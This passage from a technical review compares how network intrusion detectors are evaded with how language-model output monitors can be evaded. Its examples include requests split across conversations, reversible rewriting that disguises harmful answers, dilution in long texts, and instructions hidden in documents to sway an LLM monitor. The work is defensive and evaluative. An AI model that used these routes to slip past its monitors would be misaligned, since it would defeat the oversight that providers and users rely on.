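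RFC 5722 amended the IPv6 standard in 2009 to ban overlapping fragments, and the main standard has included the ban since 2017. A recipient that finds an overlap must discard all of that packet's fragments. If every machine complied, a detector would need only one policy for overlaps in IPv6, and an attacker would gain nothing by sending them.

Such a rule takes far fewer resources to run than normalisation or a database of profiles. But it depends entirely on operating system makers, and a detector cannot rely on the rule until the protected machines follow it.

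### Overlapping data in the 2025 tests

Aubard and colleagues tested how well these defences work on current software by checking Suricata, Snort and Zeek against recent versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and the BSD family. Two pieces can overlap in nine ways, depending on where each begins and ends and which arrives first, so the four operating system families give 36 comparisons for each protocol. The researchers set Snort and Suricata to the policy intended for each recipient.

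| Detector | IPv4 mismatches | IPv6 mismatches | TCP mismatches | Combinations of system and protocol with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 8 of 36 (22%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 9 of 12 |
| Snort | 4 of 36 (11%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 6 of 12 |
| Zeek | 9 of 36 (25%) | 28 of 36 (78%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 11 of 12 |

Target-based reassembly worked very well for TCP. Snort and Suricata each disagreed with the recipient in one case, while Zeek, which uses a single policy, disagreed in 11. TCP behaviour had barely changed since Novak and Sturges tested it, so their policies were still accurate. But Windows and Linux had changed how they handle IPv4 fragments, and the detectors had not been fully updated to match.

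The percentages are a poor measure of risk, because an attacker who knows of one usable mismatch can choose it every time. The type of mismatch matters more. In all of Snort's mismatches on IPv4 and IPv6, the recipient discarded data that Snort accepted. An attacker could use these to cause false alarms or feed harmful data to Snort itself, but not to deliver an attack that Snort would miss.

The ban on overlapping IPv6 fragments only partly worked. Operating systems should discard all nine types of overlap, but when Aubard and colleagues tested one overlap at a time, Windows, Linux and the BSD systems accepted six types and Solaris accepted eight.

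#### Three overlapping pieces

A second study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to sets of three pieces and varied what came before and after the overlap. Its tool, PYROLYSE, generates every possible arrangement, giving 10,362 test cases for each version of IP and 4,642 for TCP. The researchers used it to test 23 implementations, including operating systems, detectors, network cards and software for small devices.

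Researchers found 15 different behaviours for IPv4, 14 for IPv6 and 14 for TCP. Five of the six operating-system families had changed at least one of their policies within ten years. Versions 8 and 9 of Debian, a Linux system, gave the same result in only 44% of the IPv4 test cases. Snort's default policy for IP imitates an older Linux, and it disagreed with current Debian versions in 66% of the IPv4 cases.

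Aubard and colleagues also checked whether a detector that handles two pieces correctly can handle three. They again matched the policy to the recipient and used TCP, the protocol on which the detectors had done best. Snort and Suricata agreed with Windows, Debian and OpenBSD on every two-piece test and disagreed with Solaris once. The table gives the detectors' mismatches on 409 arrangements of three pieces.

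| Recipient | Suricata | Snort |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 12 (2.9%) | 0 |
| Debian 12 | 21 (5.1%) | 15 (3.7%) |
| Solaris 11.4 | 40 (9.8%) | 36 (8.8%) |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | 30 (7.3%) | 42 (10.3%) |

Both detectors apply their two-piece rules repeatedly, comparing each new piece with the earlier ones in turn. Operating systems do not always do this. Linux, for example, appears to merge neighbouring pieces to save memory. A third piece then overlaps one long piece instead of a short one, and a different rule decides which data Linux keeps. Developers who add such a feature may not intend to change how the system resolves overlaps.

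Aubard and colleagues tried to predict the three-piece results by adding mechanisms like this one to the two-piece rules, but succeeded for only 25 of 61 combinations of implementation and protocol. They therefore recommend that detectors raise an alert whenever more than two pieces overlap. The number of false alarms this would cause is unknown, because the latest study they found of overlaps in real traffic dates from 2008. Handley and colleagues had already warned that ordinary networks carry a noticeable amount of strange but harmless traffic, including inconsistent overlaps.

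The IPv6 ban on overlapping fragments looks somewhat more effective in the wider tests. Implementations behaved more alike on IPv6 than on IPv4, and all the operating systems except Solaris discarded about 80% of the test cases. Four implementations discarded every overlap, as the standard requires. This is weak evidence that their developers chose to follow the rule, because most of the software for small devices cannot reassemble IPv6 fragments at all.

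#### Errors and repairs

PYROLYSE also revealed eight programming errors. The most serious caused Suricata and Snort to leave gaps in the data they reassembled from some sets of three fragments. They could not match a signature in the missing data, even though the recipient might have that data. The error appeared in 93 to 801 test cases for Suricata and in 26 to 211 for Snort.

| Software | Errors | Response by the time of the study |
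|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 3 | Fixed one fully and two partly |
| OpenBSD | 2 | Fixed both |
| Snort | 1 | No reply |
| lwIP, for small devices | 1 | No reply |
| mirage-tcpip, for specialised systems | 1 | Developers were investigating |

Five of the eight errors received at least a partial fix. Suricata's gap error is listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities, and version 7.0.5 partly fixed it. Aubard and colleagues told the developers that some of the problem remained but got no answer. Zeek's developers acknowledged the mismatches from the first study, while Snort's did not respond to that report either.

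#### How much the differences matter in practice

These were laboratory tests, and an attacker in practice faces further obstacles. They must know which policies the detector and the recipient use. The data usually has to be unencrypted for evasion to matter, because a detector can't match signatures in encrypted data anyway, although Aubard and colleagues note that overlaps might still disrupt how it processes the start of an encrypted connection. Devices along the path may also drop or reassemble fragments before they reach either machine.

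Automated searches for ways around detectors and censorship systems have found few that use overlaps. The tool Geneva found none, and StateDiver found one, which was complicated. Studies of censorship systems reported success with overlaps until 2017 and failure afterwards. Aubard and colleagues suspect that the search tools missed possibilities because they did not test every arrangement, or because some of the systems they compared had the same policy. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how often attackers use overlaps against real networks.

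Aubard and colleagues recommend that all operating systems adopt the same policy, either keeping the original data or discarding overlaps. The ambiguity would gradually disappear as organisations replaced older versions. Until then, developers of detectors with configurable policies have to keep testing those policies against each new operating system release.

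## Which network defences carry over to text monitors

Reassembly, normalisation and inline blocking address cases where a network detector may not receive what the recipient receives, but can restore the data to its correct form and then recognise the attack. Text monitors differ on each of these points, so some defences carry over well and others only partly.

### What the monitor and the recipient get

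A passive network detector reads copies of packets and must infer what reaches the recipient. A language model provider generates the answer, so it can give its output monitor exactly the text it sends to the user. This resembles running a network detector on the recipient's machine, but the provider doesn't have to install the monitor on every recipient's machine because it controls the computers that produce the answers.

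A provider's monitor truncates text because of a limit on computation or input size, not because it lacks information. The provider can remove the blind spot by running the monitor on more windows or by using a larger monitor.

The provider usually has the earlier turns as well. Most language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing between requests. Applications therefore send the full conversation history with every request, as *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains. A monitor that reads only the latest message ignores text the provider has just received.

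This history can still be incomplete. If an application sends only the last 10 turns of a 30-turn conversation to save money, neither the model nor the monitor receives the first 20 turns, but the user still has the model's answers from those turns.

The provider also cannot know what a user later does with the answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a user can request permissible pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something the provider would have blocked. The provider doesn't know which pieces the user already has or can get elsewhere. A network detector has a similar problem when the effect of a packet depends on the recipient's software.

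Network operators can fill this gap because the recipient wants protection. They can probe their own machines or, as a 2007 post on the IDS mailing list describes, have the recipient's machine work with the detector in real time. A user who wants harmful instructions will not help the monitor this way.

Handley and colleagues concede that if an attacker controls the machines at both ends of a connection, a detector or normaliser can do little to stop hidden communication between them. When a user has persuaded a model to cooperate, the situation is more like this than like an attack on an unsuspecting machine. A provider can use information about the account, such as a verified identity or a record of authorised work, in place of a machine profile. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring because they consider filtering a security problem that machine learning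 alone cannot solve.

### Exact order and uncertain meaning

Reassembly is easier for text than for packets. A model writes each token once and in order, so the provider can join the pieces of a streamed answer without gaps or conflicting copies. Streamed text has no equivalent of the overlapping packets that Aubard and colleagues tested.

Normalisation carries over to text monitors at the level of characters, because different character codes can look the same on screen. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government chatbots, borrows a layer from network firewalls that converts incoming text to a standard form before classifying it. Patil cites an earlier system in which this step caught 14% of the encoding attacks that deeper defences had missed.

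Normalisation damaged some harmless network traffic. An output monitor could avoid damaging harmless text by normalising a private copy of an answer and leaving the original unchanged. But the user would still receive the original and might interpret it differently from the monitor's copy, whereas a recipient behind the network normaliser norm received the normalised traffic.

No standard determines what a text means or whether it is harmful. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 87.9% of harmful texts and 15.3% of harmless ones at 256 words when "controversial" counted as unsafe. When "controversial" counted as safe, it flagged 56.5% of the same harmful texts and 3.6% of the same harmless ones.

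Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about patterns in a text from rules about its meaning, and they prove a limit on the second kind of rule. Suppose that a model can apply any reversible rewriting to its answer and that the user may know how to undo it. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a harmful one in disguise. If P is the set of permissible answers and Σⁿ is the set of all possible answers up to length n, a rule that treats every disguised version like the original leaves only

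P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The monitor must block every answer or none if the model can carry out any rewriting and the monitor doesn't know which one the user has in mind. This proof rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still be useful, because real models make mistakes when they disguise their answers and an exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which may describe the rewriting.

The IPv6 standard removed one ambiguity by banning overlapping fragments. The closest equivalent for text is to limit a model to a set of pre-approved answers, which Glukhov and colleagues discuss. This could work for a service that only gives opening hours, but it would make a general assistant nearly useless.

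### Complete inspection without reliable detection

An exact signature matcher that searches for "umbrella" will find it whether the text has ten words or ten million. Extra harmless data makes the search longer but doesn't change the result. A learned classifier's output depends on the whole text, so harmless additions can change it, as LongGuard showed.

Joining all the text can make detection worse. When Chen and colleagues gave six guards whole texts, the mean F1 score fell from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768. With their scheme for splitting texts, it fell only from 85.0% to 79.4%. Short windows can miss harm spread over several turns, so a provider that wants to catch this as well as harm in a single passage has to check both short windows and the whole conversation.

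Full coverage doesn't fix the refusal shortcut either. Like dilution, it requires better scoring.

Returning to exact matching would avoid both problems but create a larger one, because attackers can evade it by rewording. Patil accepts this weakness in a fast outer layer and relies on the layers behind it to catch reworded attacks. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's open-source system for protecting AI agents, also states that no deterministic solutions exist for the risks it addresses.

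When a monitor is a language model, the text it inspects can also influence it. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), which applies intrusion detection to AI agents, notes that a document may contain instructions meant for the monitor. A one-way connection keeps the agent from changing the monitor's settings, but the monitor still has to read the document. The paper proposes isolating the language model, giving it no control over settings, stored records or enforcement, and treating its verdict as one piece of evidence. This limits the damage such instructions can do but does not eliminate the risk.

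Chen and colleagues measured a related effect in the guard YuFeng-XGuard. On long prompts filled with sample conversations, it gave unreadable verdicts in 88.1% of cases because the samples influenced it. Attackers can also target network detectors through the data those detectors read, but such attacks usually exploit programming errors that developers can fix. A language model has to respond to text in order to judge it, so developers cannot remove this weakness in the same way.

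### Faults, defences and limits

The last column of the table lists works that link the two fields. "Inference" marks a comparison based on separate evidence from each field.

| Fault | Network defence | Text counterpart | Limit for text | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrives in pieces | Reassembly | Joined text, or overlapping windows | Joining adds dilution; windows miss spread-out harm | Inference |
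| Several codes for the same content | Normalisation | Standard character encoding | Does not settle meaning | Patil, for prompts |
| Attack spreads over time | Detection of patterns in traffic | Memory across turns | Cannot link unrelated accounts | Patil |
| Recipient's behaviour is unknown | Profiles of machines | Information about accounts | Users may hide their purpose | Inference |
| Monitor fails or falls behind | Inline device that fails closed | Withholding unchecked text | Delays or blocks harmless answers | Inference |
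| Standard allows ambiguity | Ban on ambiguous data | Pre-approved answers | Removes most uses | Inference |
| Data attacks the monitor | Hardened detector | Isolated monitor with limited powers | Text can still sway the verdict | *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* |
| Harmless data surrounds the attack | Exact matching | Better scoring and splitting | More false alarms | Inference |

Patil also proposes refusing to answer when the safety classifier fails, but takes this rule from nuclear engineering, not from networks.

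### Delay, cost and wrongly withheld answers

#### Bounded memory

Text takes up little storage. At four characters per token, a conversation of 15,000 tokens needs about 60 kilobytes, so a million of them fit in 60 gigabytes. The computation needed to reread conversations and the provider's rules on how long it may keep them are tighter limits than storage.

Limiting a monitor's memory reduces cost without delaying or withholding answers, but it can cause more misses in text monitors than in network monitors. The pieces of a packet usually arrive close together, but a user can send one part of a task and wait weeks, until the provider has deleted it, before sending the next. Handley and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a patient attacker keeps a connection open until the detector restarts and loses its records.

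A provider could keep a compact record instead of the whole text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far a conversation has drifted, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals have softened. Patil gives each user a trust level. In its simplest form, trust rises by α after an ordinary turn and falls by β, a larger amount, after a suspicious one. If the monitor wrongly treats a share p of a harmless user's turns as suspicious, that user's trust tends to rise only when

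p < α / (α + β).

If β is 9 times α, p must be below 10%, and if β is 99 times α, it must be below 1%. A provider that reacts more harshly to suspicion therefore needs a more accurate monitor, or harmless users will gradually lose access.

#### Inline blocking

Inline checks can delay text far more than packets. The normaliser norm took about 10 microseconds per packet with all its checks on. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured the delay in a system that analyses security logs. One language-model call checks the input, another does the task and a third checks the output. Adding the checks raised the median response time from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds.

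Most of this delay affected harmless requests. Requests blocked by the input check took about half a second, because the system made only one call, while those that passed took about 10 to 15 seconds. If the input check blocks 1% of requests, 100 requests need 1 + 99 × 3 = 298 calls instead of 100.

The checks raised recall from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless log, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. All the detections came from the input check, so the test doesn't show whether the output check is worth running. Making three full calls in sequence is also slow. An activation probe, or a small monitor that runs while the model writes, should add much less delay.

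#### Failing closed

Suppose a monitor is unavailable 0.1% of the time, one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful answers when it works. Of 10 million answers, 10,000 fall within an outage. A fail-closed system withholds all of them, blocking 9,990 harmless answers to stop 10 harmful ones. During normal operation, the monitor misses about 2,000 harmful answers.

Random outages thus add little harm, and failing closed is worthwhile mainly against attackers who can cause a failure or wait for one. Excess length is the clearest example of a failure they can cause, since a user can request a long answer at any time. If the provider holds an overlong answer for a fuller check instead of refusing it, harmless users still get their answers, but later.

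Attackers can also use a fail-closed system to deny service to its other users, as they can with a normaliser. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that attackers can trigger false positives in language-model safeguards to block legitimate requests.

Flagging doubtful answers instead of blocking them means fewer answers are wrongly withheld. In a simulation with 1,436 scenarios, four layers of Patil's design had a false-positive rate of 13.8%, which fell to 2.9% when the system distinguished between flagging and blocking. But a flag doesn't stop a harmful answer unless someone acts on it in time. The layers detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios, but the share they would have blocked may be lower because this figure counts raw detections.

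#### Adding more layers

Network defenders often combine several protections so that one catches what another misses. Patil estimates how likely an attack is to get past each of four layers and multiplies the results:

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045,

or 0.045%. This calculation requires the layers to fail independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on similar language models. Guards trained on similar data can share the refusal shortcut, for example. Patil also considers strongly correlated failures and reports a success rate of 8.2% for attacks, although the paper's formula gives about 4%. Both figures depend on estimates for the individual layers, not on tests of the complete system. They still illustrate why a provider gains more from monitors with different weaknesses than from several similar ones.

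### Tests by length, position and turn

In 1998, according to Ptacek and Newsham, there were no credible public evaluations of network detectors, and the trade press compared products by features and ease of use. They wrote test scripts that could check a new product in minutes, and they hoped others would extend them into a shared framework. By 2001, Handley and colleagues report, defenders had developed toolkits for testing detectors against evasion. But according to the 2007 post on the IDS mailing list, some tests that covered evasion were proprietary, so outsiders could not easily judge the results.

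Later researchers made the tests more systematic. Aubard and colleagues derived their nine types of overlap using a method from logic that lists every way two intervals can relate. The tests in 10 of 13 earlier studies did not cover all nine.

Developers of text monitors have also begun to share tools. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, lead author on Meta's paper about the system, compares it to Snort, Zeek and Sigma (a shared format for detection rules). The comparison covers sharing detectors and policies, but not tests for positional blind spots.

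#### A grid of results

A tester cannot list every possible harmful text, but can systematically vary the length, position and number of turns. LongGuard already uses eight lengths and five positions, which makes 40 combinations. Adding four numbers of turns would make 160, although some would make little sense, such as a short text spread over 50 turns. To estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs up to 96 harmful texts per combination, or 15,360 in total. LongGuard has 17,600 harmful texts, so a test of this size is feasible. The test would also need harmless texts for each combination to measure false positives.

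A high average can hide a weak combination, just as it can hide missed harm that begins late. An attacker can choose the weak combination every time, so testers should report the weakest one alongside the average. The lowest of 160 results will be partly due to chance, so they should retest that combination with new texts.

The time of detection matters as well. Pramod and colleagues divide recall into three parts,

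R = ρ_early + ρ_timed + ρ_late,

for the shares of harmful conversations that a monitor first flags before, during and after the harm window. A late flag counts fully towards ordinary recall even if the agent has already sent stolen data to an attacker. For a streaming monitor, a similar report could state how many harmful tokens the user received before the monitor stopped the answer.

#### Who asks for such reports

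Chen and colleagues want developers to treat text length as "a first-class axis" in training and evaluation. Pramod and colleagues call for tests that measure when a monitor catches harm, not just whether it does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* criticises the continued reliance on single-turn tests and proposes measuring the time to detection at a fixed threshold. None of these recommendations is binding, and each covers only part of the grid.

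Even a complete grid would not show how a monitor performs against an attacker who studies it. Patil cites work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 defences. For most of these, the reported attack success rate had been near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of resistance to a deliberate attacker.

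Publishing every test item would also let developers tune their monitors to the test. An independent evaluator could instead publish the method and the results for each combination, keep the harmful texts private and replace them regularly. Outsiders could then judge what the evaluator had tested, which they could not do with the proprietary network tests of 2007.
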